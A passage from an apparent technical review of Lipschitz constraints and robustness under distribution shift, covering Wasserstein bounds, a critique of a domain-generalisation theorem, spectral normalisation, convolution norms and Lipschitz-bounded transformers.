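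For W₁, the worst expected loss is at most the mean training loss plus ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input. The argument is the same as for the transport bound. For a linear classifier with weights w, fixed labels and a hinge or logistic loss, the two sides are equal, and the worst-case loss is

(mean training loss) + ρ‖w‖.

If an adversary can move 100 training examples by an average distance of ρ = 0.1, the distances can total 10. The adversary may move one example by the full 10 and leave the rest in place, so the steepest slope anywhere can matter, even far from the data.

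The Wasserstein-2 distance, which averages squared distances and then takes the root, makes long moves expensive. With the same ρ, a single example can now move by at most 1, while all 100 together can move by 0.1 each. To first order, moving example i by a distance tᵢ in its steepest direction raises its loss by tᵢ·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The best use of the budget is to make tᵢ proportional to gᵢ, which gives

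worst-case loss ≈ (mean loss) + ρ·√((g₁² + … + gₙ²)/n).

If instead every example may move by up to ρ, as in adversarial training, the penalty is ρ times the plain average of the gᵢ. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) also links W₁ to a Lipschitz penalty and W₂ to a gradient penalty. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends the equivalence between worst-case training and penalties to more losses and transport costs, and explicitly constructs the approximate worst-case distributions.

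The gradient here is that of the loss, whereas the Jacobian penalty acts on the embedding. By the chain rule, gᵢ is at most L_loss·L_h·‖J(xᵢ)‖_F, so if the head's Lipschitz constant is bounded, a small average of ‖J‖_F² keeps the first-order worst-case loss small. The Jacobian penalty is stricter than a penalty on the loss gradient because it penalises change in every direction in feature space, including those that do not affect the loss. It also stays active on examples that the network classifies with confidence, where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is nearly zero even if the features change steeply.

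Both penalties approximate worst-case training only for small shifts. Gao and colleagues show that the error of this approximation is at most H·ρ² if the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most H. A ReLU network has kinks, so there may be no finite H. In the earlier example of two clumps of numbers, every penalty on measured slopes is zero, yet moving an input across the gap changes its feature by 1. A shift from day to night is much too large for slopes measured at daytime images to predict the loss.

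Worst-case training also needs a radius, the permitted distance between the training distribution and the new one, which the training data do not provide. In *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on representation learning, Zhai (2025) notes that this distance has to come from prior knowledge about the new distribution, and concludes that generalising under shift is extremely hard in theory and in practice. He analyses methods that reweight training examples. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions over inputs that never occurred in training, but most distributions in the ball will never occur in practice. Training against the ball spreads protection over all directions in which inputs can move, according to the distance each movement covers.

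### An over-matched embedding

Domain generalisation methods often train the embedding so that its features have the same distribution in every training environment. Shui and colleagues argue that the network can still be fragile when this matching succeeds in training, which is their motivation for a smooth embedding.

Their example has one input coordinate and two environments, with inputs from 0 to 2 in the first and from 3 to 5 in the second. The embedding is

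- φ(x) = x for x from 0 to 2
- φ(x) = x − 2 for x from 3 to 4
- φ(x) = 5 − x for x above 4 and up to 5

and the head predicts class +1 if z is below 1 and class −1 if it is above. In both environments the features of class +1 fill the range from 0 to 1 and those of class −1 the range from 1 to 2. The match is perfect and the training error is zero. But φ jumps from 2 to 1 at x = 4, where the second environment changes class. When a new environment carries inputs across that point without changing their class, the network gets them wrong. Shui and colleagues call such an embedding over-matched.

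The example shows that matched features guarantee little elsewhere, but it does not show that smoothness would help. If the middle rule is changed to φ(x) = 5 − x for all x from 3 to 5, with φ(x) = 2 between 2 and 3, the new embedding is continuous and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its features match just as well if the inputs are spread evenly over each interval. It also crosses z = 1 at the same inputs as the original embedding, x = 1 and x = 4, so it makes the same predictions in both environments and the same mistakes on inputs that cross x = 4. The classes touch at x = 4, so any accurate classifier has to switch there.

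### The theorem of Shui, Wang and Gagné

Shui and colleagues measure shift by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far it moves. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) notes that if any two different inputs count as a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance becomes total variation and every bounded loss is Lipschitz.

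Their theorem uses the balanced error, which averages the expected loss within each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The loss lies between 0 and 1. The embedding may be random: given an input x, it draws the feature vector from a distribution Φ(·|x). The other quantities are

- κ, the largest total variation between the features of the same class in any two source environments
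- ε, the largest total variation, over the classes, between the new inputs of a class and those in the nearest source environment
- α, the Dobrushin coefficient of the embedding, which is the largest total variation between Φ(·|x) and Φ(·|x′) over all pairs of inputs.

The theorem states that

balanced error in the new environment ≤ (average balanced error in the sources) + κ + α·ε.

For each class, the new inputs can be produced by moving a share of at most ε of the inputs in the nearest source environment. After the random embedding, any two inputs have feature distributions that overlap by at least 1 − α, so the new and old features differ by at most α·ε in total variation. Because the loss lies between 0 and 1, its average also changes by at most α·ε. Going from the nearest source environment to the others changes the average loss by at most a further κ. Averaging over environments and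 classes completes the proof.

Training can reduce the source error and κ, but a small κ does not guarantee that the features match outside the sources. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a spurious feature, most methods made the features match only on the training environments. Training cannot reduce ε, which depends on the data. If no image in the new environment could have occurred in a source environment, ε is 1, even if each new image is a very slightly darker copy of a source image.

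α is the term that is supposed to reward a smooth embedding. For an ordinary network it cannot. If φ is deterministic and gives two inputs different features, their feature distributions are two separate points with no overlap, so α = 1. This is true of every embedding that is not constant, whether its Lipschitz constant is 0.01 or a million. The theorem then reduces to source error + κ + ε, which contains no measure of smoothness.

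### Adding noise, and a stray dimension

To bring in the Lipschitz constant, Shui and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the features, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. If no two inputs lie more than D apart, their Lemma 2 states that

α ≤ √2·√(1 − exp(−L_φ²D²/(8dσ²))).

The d in the exponent is a mistake. The right-hand side has the form of a standard bound on total variation by the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions. For two Gaussians with the same covariance σ²I, the Hellinger distance depends on the squared distance between the means divided by 8σ², not by 8dσ². This is because the axes can be rotated so that the two means differ in only one coordinate. The noise in the other d − 1 coordinates is then identical for both distributions and does not affect the distance. The lemma's formula would hold if each coordinate had noise of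 variance dσ². The journal version of the paper, which states the lemma with the d, also defines total variation without the usual factor of ½. That definition would let α reach 2, but the √2 in the lemma comes from the definition with the ½.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, give the exact value. If two means are t standard deviations apart, the total variation is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −t/2 and t/2, in any number of dimensions. With 512 features, the formulas compare as follows:

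| Distance between means | Lemma 2, d = 512 | Lemma 2 without d | Exact total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1σ | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 2σ | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 4σ | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| 10σ | 0.22 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

When the means are 4σ apart, the published lemma makes two distributions that barely overlap look nearly identical. Without the d, the bound is correct but drops below 1 only when the means are less than about 2.35σ apart, so the exact formula is better. Polyanskiy and Wu also show that α equals 1 if the inputs are bounded only on average, so the lemma requires a strict limit D. For the 150,528-value photographs, D can be as large as 388, so reducing α to 0.68 requires L_φ·388 ≤ 2σ, or L_φ ≤ σ/194.

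Even with the correct formula, noise does not help in the case that matters most. Take two classes and a noiseless network that fits the sources without error and with κ = 0. Its bound is ε. Now add noise until α < 1. Some inputs of either class produce the same features, and no head can have a balanced source error below (1 − α)/2. The new bound is therefore at least

(1 − α)/2 + α·ε = ε + (1 − α)(½ − ε),

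which is larger than ε whenever ε is below ½. If ε = 0.3, lowering α from 1 to 0.6 raises the bound from 0.3 to at least 0.38. If ε is above ½, the bound is at least ½ for every α, and guessing does as well. A smaller α can improve the bound only for tasks on which the noiseless network already makes errors or fails to match the features. Shui and colleagues do report better accuracy after adding a Jacobian penalty, but the networks in those experiments have no such noise, so the theorem cannot be the explanation.

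Noisy features are more useful in combination with transport. By the exact formula, the total variation between the noisy features of x and x′ is at most 0.4·L_φ‖x − x′‖/σ. Pairing the old and new inputs of a class as in the transport bound then limits the change in its error to

0.4·L_φ·W₁(p_y, q_y)/σ.

Smoothness matters here, and a small shift in the features has only a small effect even if ε = 1. Suppose the two classes lie 8σ apart in feature space and a shift moves every feature vector by 0.5σ. The noise causes almost no errors in training, and each class's feature distribution changes by 0.20 in total variation. The bound of Shui and colleagues would be about 1, since α and ε are both close to 1. The noise also fixes the scale of the embedding, so the head needs no Lipschitz limit. The difficulty with pixel distances remains, because W₁ is still measured on the raw inputs.

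### A smooth shortcut

None of these bounds distinguishes a useful feature from a spurious one, and a limit on the Lipschitz constant can favour the spurious one. For example, suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input has two coordinates, a core feature equal to y and a spurious feature that equals 3y in training and −3y after the shift.

A linear classifier with weights (w₁, w₂) has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a Lipschitz constant equal to the length of its weight vector. Its training margin, here y times the score, is w₁ + 3w₂. Among classifiers with a training margin of 1, the one with the smallest constant has weights (0.1, 0.3) and a constant of 0.32. After the shift its margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it gets every example wrong. Keeping a margin of at least 1 in both environments requires w₁ ≥ 1, and the smallest constant that allows this is 1, with weights (1, 0). A classifier with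 a training margin of 1 needs a constant above 0.53 just to stay correct after the shift, so limiting the constant to 0.5 while requiring that training margin rules out every such classifier.

The transport bound holds in this example but ranks the classifiers the wrong way round. Each input moves a distance of 6. With the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), both classifiers have a training loss of 0:

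| Weights | Lipschitz constant | Transport bound on the new loss | Actual new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Worst-case training has the same outcome. Gao and colleagues' exact result shows that it minimises the hinge loss plus ρ‖w‖. For every radius ρ below 3.16, the solution is (0.1, 0.3). Above 3.16 it is (0, 0), which ignores the input. No radius produces (1, 0), even though a ball of radius 6 contains the actual shift. That ball also contains distributions in which the core feature changes, and these are closer to the training distribution because the classes are only 2 apart in the core feature but 6 apart in the spurious one.

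A few counterexamples in the training data do not necessarily prevent this. If one training example in ten has the flipped sign, minimising the hinge loss alone gives a classifier that is correct on all examples, since weights such as (1, 0) reach zero loss. With a penalty ρ‖w‖, the solution stays at (1, 0) up to ρ = 0.2, then becomes flatter by fitting the flipped examples less well. Between about 0.24 and 2.6 it misclassifies all of them, so the penalty creates an error under shift that unpenalised training would have avoided. Above that range the weights are zero.

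The outcome depends on the scale of the two features. If the spurious feature were 0.3y instead of 3y, the flattest classifier with margin 1 would have weights of about (0.92, 0.28), and its margin after the sign change would be 0.83. Smoothness therefore protects against shortcuts that change the input only slightly, such as a faint texture, and encourages those that change it a lot. In Waterbirds the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird does, so a limit measured in pixel distance may well favour the background. Dividing the spurious coordinate by ten before training would turn 3y into 0.3y, but this requires knowing which coordinate is spurious.

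## How spectral normalisation works and what it guarantees

The transport bound requires a Lipschitz constant that holds beyond the training data, and spectral normalisation provides one by limiting the network's weights. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for systems in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Training these systems is often unstable if nothing limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its input. The method works in the same way on an embedding.

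### The algorithm

Each layer stores an ordinary weight matrix W and a vector u, which starts out random and has one entry for each output of the layer. At every training update, the algorithm goes through these steps for each layer:

1. Compute v = Wᵀu and rescale v to length 1.
2. Replace u with Wv and rescale it to length 1.
3. Estimate the spectral norm as σ̂ = uᵀWv.
4. Run the network with W̄ = W/σ̂ in place of W.
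5. Differentiate the loss with respect to W, through the division by σ̂, and take a gradient step on W.

Steps 1 and 2 make up one round of power iteration. Multiplying by Wᵀ and then W stretches u most along the singular direction with the largest singular value, so u turns towards that direction. For example, if W = diag(2, 1) and u starts with two equal entries, the estimate of the spectral norm is 1.84 after one round and 1.99 after two, compared with a true value of 2.

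One round of power iteration from a random start would often give a poor estimate of a large matrix's largest singular value. Miyato and colleagues therefore keep u from one update to the next. Because W changes little between updates, each round builds on the earlier ones, and one round per update was enough in their experiments.

Power iteration can only underestimate the spectral norm, as Gouk and colleagues point out, so W̄ usually has a norm slightly above 1. In the discriminator that Miyato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the norms mostly stayed between 1 and 1.05. Ten layers that each have a norm of 1.05 have a product bound of 1.63, so a strict guarantee requires computing the norms more accurately after training.

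The gradient in step 5 differs from the usual one. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W̄, the gradient with respect to W is

(1/σ̂)·(G − λuvᵀ),

where λ is the sum of the products of matching entries of G and W̄. When a larger W̄ would lower the loss, λ is negative, and the extra term makes the gradient step reduce the largest singular value. Miyato and colleagues interpret this term as a penalty whose strength depends on the data and which stops a layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction.

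Rescaling W leaves W̄ unchanged, so the gradient is always perpendicular to W. Every plain gradient step therefore makes W longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. The effect of a step on W̄ is proportional to 1/σ̂², so learning slows as W grows. Weight decay counters this growth by shrinking all weights slightly at each update.

### Penalties, caps and orthogonal layers

Several related methods also act on the spectral norms of the weights, but they have different effects on the singular values. This table shows what each does to two example matrices when the limit is 1:

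| Method | Singular values 2, 1, 0.5 become | Singular values 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 become |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Projection by rescaling | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | unchanged |
| Clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 | unchanged |
| Orthogonalisation | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One step of a spectral-norm penalty (strength 0.1) | 1.8, 1, 0.5 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.1 |

Yoshida and Miyato proposed the spectral norm penalty in 2017, before spectral normalisation, in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*. The penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with each layer's spectral norm. A layer can still keep a large norm if that lowers the rest of the loss by enough, so the penalty does not guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant. Gouk and colleagues also object that it penalises the sum of the norms, whereas the bound on the network's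 Lipschitz constant depends on their product. Two layers with norms 4 and 0.25 have the same product as two layers with norm 1, but their sum is 4.25 instead of 2.

Gouk and colleagues use a projection instead. After each update, they replace W with

W / max(1, ‖W‖/c),

where c is a chosen cap. This overwrites the stored weights, so the gradient does not pass through the division, and a matrix already within the cap stays as it is. A network of D such layers has a product bound of c^D. With ten layers, c = 1.2 allows a constant of 6.2 and c = 2 allows 1,024.

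Dividing a matrix by its norm also shrinks singular values that were already small enough. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, argue that this can greatly change how a layer behaves, so they clip only the values above the cap. Gouk and colleagues describe their rescaled matrix as the closest one within the cap. This is true in spectral norm, but the clipped matrix is equally close in that norm and at least as close in Frobenius norm. Clipping used to require a full singular value decomposition. The 2024 method tracks the largest singular value with one round of power iteration per update and clips it every 100 updates.

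Orthogonal layers have all their singular values equal to 1, so they don't weaken a signal in any direction, except that a layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions. Luo and colleagues list several ways to build them. The Cayley transform turns any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹. Björck's method starts from an ordinary matrix and repeatedly replaces each singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98 after three rounds.

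Miyato and colleagues compared spectral normalisation with an orthogonality penalty, which pulls all singular values towards 1. They object that the penalty gives equal weight to features the network would be better off ignoring. When they widened the discriminator's last layers, the generated images got worse under the penalty but not under spectral normalisation.

### A convolution is not its reshaped kernel

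A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image. A 3 × 3 kernel with 8 input and 8 output channels has 576 weights, which can be arranged as a matrix with 8 rows and 72 columns. Miyato and colleagues apply power iteration to this reshaped matrix. However, the layer's operation corresponds to a far larger matrix, in which the same weights recur at every position of the image, and the two matrices generally have different spectral norms.

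For example, take one input channel, one output channel and a 3 × 3 kernel with all nine weights equal to 1/3. The reshaped matrix is a single row with Euclidean norm 1, so its spectral norm is 1 and normalisation does not change it. But on an image with the same value at every pixel, each output is 9 × 1/3 = 3 times the input. If the image wraps around at its edges, the layer's true Lipschitz constant is 3. Ten of these layers with ReLUs between them form a network with a supposed Lipschitz bound of 1, but it stretches some distances by a factor of 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

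The ratio between a convolution's true norm and the norm of its reshaped kernel depends on the weights, although Miyato and colleagues write that padding and stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) change the norm only by a predefined constant. For a 3 × 3 kernel with a single nonzero weight, the two norms are equal. In general, with stride 1 and wrap-around edges, the true norm of a k × k convolution is between 1 and k times the reshaped one. It can't be more than k times larger because each pixel appears in only k² of the patches that the kernel multiplies. Dividing by k as well would restore a valid bound, but it would shrink many layers more than necessary.

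One exact method, from *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018), uses the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. A convolution with wrap-around edges and stride 1 acts on each frequency separately, through a small matrix with one row and one column per channel. Together, the singular values of these matrices are those of the whole layer. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels, this takes about a million times fewer operations than decomposing the full matrix, ignoring constant factors.

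For other kinds of padding and stride, Gouk and colleagues run power iteration on the convolution itself. They multiply by W with a forward pass through the layer and by Wᵀ with the corresponding backward pass, which avoids building the large matrix. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues extend this to any layer that is linear apart from a constant shift, by taking the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖², which equals WᵀWx. They compared their clipping method with earlier ones across different padding and strides, and only theirs reached the target norm of 1 in every case.

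Clipping and orthogonalisation are also limited in convolutions, because a small kernel cannot produce every set of singular values. For example, a 1 × 1 kernel with one channel multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal and none can be lowered alone. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove similar restrictions for larger kernels.

Using the wrong norm does not necessarily make a network less accurate. *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (Boissin, Massena and colleagues, 2026) examines Muon, an optimiser that replaces each gradient matrix with an orthogonal one before taking a step. Implementations of Muon use the reshaped kernel for convolutions. A corrected version that orthogonalises the actual convolution reached about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Pushing the updates closer to exact orthogonality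 sometimes made training worse. These experiments concern updates rather than constraints on the weights, but they suggest that the reshaping shortcut can work well in practice even though it invalidates the guarantee.

### Residual connections and batch normalisation

A residual network can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even when every layer's spectral norm is normalised to 1, because each block x + g(x) can double distances. Miyato and colleagues also used a residual discriminator on CIFAR-10. It has four of these blocks and a step that sums each feature over an 8 × 8 grid, which alone can increase distances by a factor of 8.

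If the constant of g is at most c < 1, each block satisfies

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

The lower limit means different inputs can't end up with the same features, and some classifiers use this property to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Both limits weaken with depth. For ten blocks and c = 0.9, distances can grow by a factor of up to 613 or shrink by a factor of up to ten billion.

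An alternative is to take a weighted average of the two branches, so that each of N blocks computes (1 − 1/N)·x + g(x)/N. If every g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. If every g has a constant L_g > 1, the product bound is (1 + (L_g − 1)/N)^N, which stays below e^(L_g − 1) at any depth. This limit is about 2.7 for L_g = 2 and 8,100 for L_g = 10.

Batch normalisation can cancel spectral normalisation. During training, it subtracts each feature's mean over a batch of examples and divides by the feature's standard deviation. If spectral normalisation divides the preceding layer's weights by σ̂, each feature and its standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the output of batch normalisation stays the same (apart from the effect of ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The network can then compute the same functions as before, and dividing the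 weights by σ̂ only affects how fast it learns.

A valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant must also account for batch normalisation. Gouk and colleagues cap the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation, computing it from a running average of the variance because single-batch values are noisy. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues instead clip the convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one linear operation, which avoids the looser bound that comes from multiplying their separate norms.

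### A bound of 1 and a true constant of 0.25

Even in a plain network with correct norms, spectral normalisation controls only the product bound. The first two layers of the earlier ten-layer example, diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), have a product bound of 4, but their true Lipschitz constant on positive inputs is 1.

Spectral normalisation divides each matrix by 2, which gives diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). The product bound is now 1, as intended, but the network multiplies every positive input by 0.25. The network was already as smooth as required before normalisation, which made it four times flatter. In the full ten-layer network, the bound after normalisation is still 1, but the true Lipschitz constant on positive inputs is 1/1,024.

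During training, gradient descent can adjust the layers so that the directions they stretch line up. But the constraint favours networks whose layers line up over equally smooth ones whose layers do not. Two networks with the same guarantee can also have very different slopes, so an experiment that compares "1-Lipschitz" networks does not necessarily compare equally smooth ones.

### What the constraint prevents a network from computing

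When a spectrally normalised ReLU network computes a nonlinear function, its slope is below the permitted maximum for at least some inputs. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so normalising both divides the output by 2 and the network computes |x|/2 instead.

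No other arrangement of ReLU layers avoids this loss completely. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, consider networks with a single output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most 1, and activation functions that act on one number at a time, never decrease and have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. They prove that such a network must be linear if its slope is exactly 1 at almost every input, so it cannot compute |x|.

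One remedy is an activation function that sorts its inputs. Sorting only reorders the entries of a vector, so it preserves the vector's Euclidean norm. With this activation, a network can compute |x| using two layers of norm 1. The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2, sorting in descending order gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2.

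In a small experiment, Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to fit sin(x) + cos(19x)/5, a slow wave with a fast ripple on top. With a cap of 1 per layer, the networks failed to fit even the slow wave, although sin(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With somewhat larger caps they fitted the slow wave but not the ripple, and with still larger caps they fitted both. Gouk and colleagues attribute the failure at a cap of 1 to the optimiser, but the theorem of Anil and colleagues suggests that the ReLUs may also be responsible, since a network must be nonlinear to fit a wave.

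The loss of slope matters less for classification, because Béthune and colleagues' rescaling argument also applies to spectral normalisation in a plain ReLU network. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm and adjusting the biases to match divides all the class scores by the same positive number, so the predicted classes stay the same.

The training loss has to allow for the smaller scores, though. Suppose two training images of different classes lie 0.1 apart and the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The difference between the two class scores can change by at most √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.14 between the images. At best, the correct class scores 0.07 higher on both, which the softmax converts to a probability of about 52%. The cross-entropy loss stays high even though both predictions are correct. Multiplying the scores by a temperature of 100 before computing the loss raises the probability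 to 99.9%. Such scaling also enabled Béthune and colleagues' network to memorise random labels.

The lost slope weakens the guarantee. A classifier based on |x|/2 has half the margin of one based on |x|, but spectral normalisation gives both a Lipschitz bound of 1, so the guaranteed radius is half of what it could be. Each additional nonlinear layer can reduce the radius further.

Rescaling does not work for residual networks with c < 1, because it can't shrink the skip connection, which copies x. If the input and the feature are each a single number, every block has a slope of at least 1 − c, so the feature always increases with the input. A linear head can then place only one boundary between two classes, so it cannot learn to separate inputs near 0 from those on either side of them.

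### Why attention has no global constant

A transformer represents each word or word fragment, called a token, as a vector. Self-attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The output for a token is an average of all the values, weighted by a softmax of the dot products between that token's query and all the keys. Changing one token therefore changes the weights as well as the values, and the effect of the change in weights grows with the size of the vectors.

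Dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, as an example with three single-number tokens shows. Let the tokens be x, a and −a, and let the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. At x = 0, the first output changes at a rate of 1/3 + 2a²/3 as x changes. This rate is 1 for a = 1, about 67 for a = 10 and about 6,667 for a = 100, and it grows without limit as a increases.

A local bound exists if something limits the size of the vectors. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measure a sequence by its largest token, where the size of a token is the root mean square of its entries. They divide the dot products by the query dimension d instead of the usual √d. Attention as a function of the queries q, keys k and values v then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

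max(1, ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖)).

For vectors of size at most 1, this bound is 1. With the usual √d scaling, the same proof gives a second term that is √d times larger, so a typical dimension of 64 leads to a bound of 8. The output of attention is also divided by 3, because each token supplies a query, a key and a value.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers in which every operation has a finite Lipschitz constant on the vectors it can receive. They removed layer normalisation, used the averaged residual connections described above, divided the GELU activation by its largest slope, 1.1289, and limited each token's initial vector to size 1. They also limited the norms of all other weight matrices throughout training. They measure vectors by root mean square, so their matrix norm is the spectral norm multiplied by √(inputs/outputs).

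They compared seven ways of limiting a matrix W:

- ordinary weight decay, which multiplies W by a number slightly below 1 at each update
- the penalty of Yoshida and Miyato, which reduces only the largest singular value
- spectral normalisation
- orthogonalisation
- a "spectral hammer", which sets the largest singular value to the cap and leaves the others alone
- a "soft cap", which approximates clipping with two simple polynomials
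- a "hard cap", which approximates clipping more closely.

The soft cap replaces each singular value s with t = s − αs³, and then replaces t with t + αt³. With α = 0.1, this reduces a singular value of 2 to 1.37 but changes one of 0.2 by less than 0.0001. The soft cap needs only matrix multiplications, which are fast on the chips used for training.

The choice of optimiser affected the results as much as the choice of constraint. AdamW, the standard optimiser for transformers, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, so nothing limits the spectral norm of its steps. A Muon step has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. Combined with weight decay of strength λ, the norm w of a matrix can grow only until growth and decay balance:

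w(1 − λη) + η = w, so w = 1/λ.

With Muon, ordinary weight decay thus strictly caps each weight matrix's spectral norm at 1/λ, or 10 for λ = 0.1. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) derives essentially the same cap, allowing for a matrix that starts above it, and multiplies the caps of all layers to bound the network's Lipschitz constant. In a convolution trained with the usual version of Muon, the cap applies to the kernel reshaped into a matrix, so the convolution's true norm can be larger.

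Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small plain networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. With weight decay or spectral normalisation, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW at a lower Lipschitz bound. Among the plain networks trained with Muon, only spectral normalisation and the two caps lowered the bound while coming within 1 percentage point of weight decay's accuracy. The bound may reveal little about accuracy, since two plain networks both reached about 45% with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when an adversary altered the images, but the two also differed in optimiser and type of constraint.

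A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer with AdamW. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may be poorly tuned. The lowest loss they found, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

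Internet text was much harder. The following results are for models with 145 million parameters, and accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly:

| Model | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline without constraints | 0.7 billion | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation, cap 1 | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
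| Hard cap, 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap, 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation, cap 8 | 0.7 billion | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation, cap 16 | 2.8 billion | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training data and a bound that is useless as a guarantee. The main reason for its size is attention. With a cap of 16, a block can multiply the bound on the size of the vectors by roughly ten. The local bound for attention contains the square of that size, and the model has 12 attention layers. The squares alone multiply to more than 10²⁰⁰. The real activations stayed small, at most 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens, so the model operated nowhere near this worst case. (The formula for the feed-forward blocks also divides by 1.1289 once too often, which makes the published bounds slightly too low.)

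Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 guarantees little in a language model, because inputs change by whole tokens. Replacing one token can move its initial vector by up to 2, so the outputs may still move by 20.

With the weight constraint, the models trained stably without layer normalisation or the other usual safeguards. The same architecture diverged without the constraint. The stability comes from keeping each layer's norm moderate and does not require a small Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

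### Larger models

Researchers have since applied spectral limits to much larger transformers, mainly for stability. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) hold every hidden weight matrix at a fixed spectral norm and choose updates that leave this norm unchanged to first order. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a narrow model with 200 layers.

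The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached AdamW's final validation loss in 19% fewer steps, compared with 12% fewer for Muon. Its average accuracy on eight language benchmarks was 56.4%, against 54.8% for AdamW and 55.3% for Muon. A simpler variant, which rescales each matrix to the fixed norm before a Muon step, averaged 56.2% and took 1% longer per step than Muon. This variant is close to spectral normalisation, except that it overwrites the stored weights and does not differentiate through the division.

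These models have no enforced Lipschitz bound as a whole, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model keeps its normalisation layers, which can magnify small vectors enormously. The results from Xie and colleagues show that limiting each layer's spectral norm can help at this scale, even without a useful bound on how far the whole network stretches distances.

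## How the Jacobian penalty works and what it guarantees

Unlike spectral normalisation, the Jacobian penalty acts only at inputs sampled during training. It changes the training objective to

(average loss) + (λ/2)·(average of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the sampled inputs),

where the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### From double backpropagation to the embedding

The method grew out of double backpropagation. *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) adds a penalty to the loss equal to the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The aim is for small changes in an input to leave the network's output nearly unchanged. Because the penalty contains a derivative, training has to differentiate twice. The paper derives the formulas for one hidden layer, and *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019)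 gives rules for networks in general.

Later methods penalise the Jacobian of the class scores or of the embedding instead of the loss gradient. For a linear head with matrix W_h and the cross-entropy loss, the chain rule connects all three:

J_f = W_h·J and ∇ₓ loss = J_fᵀ(p − e_y).

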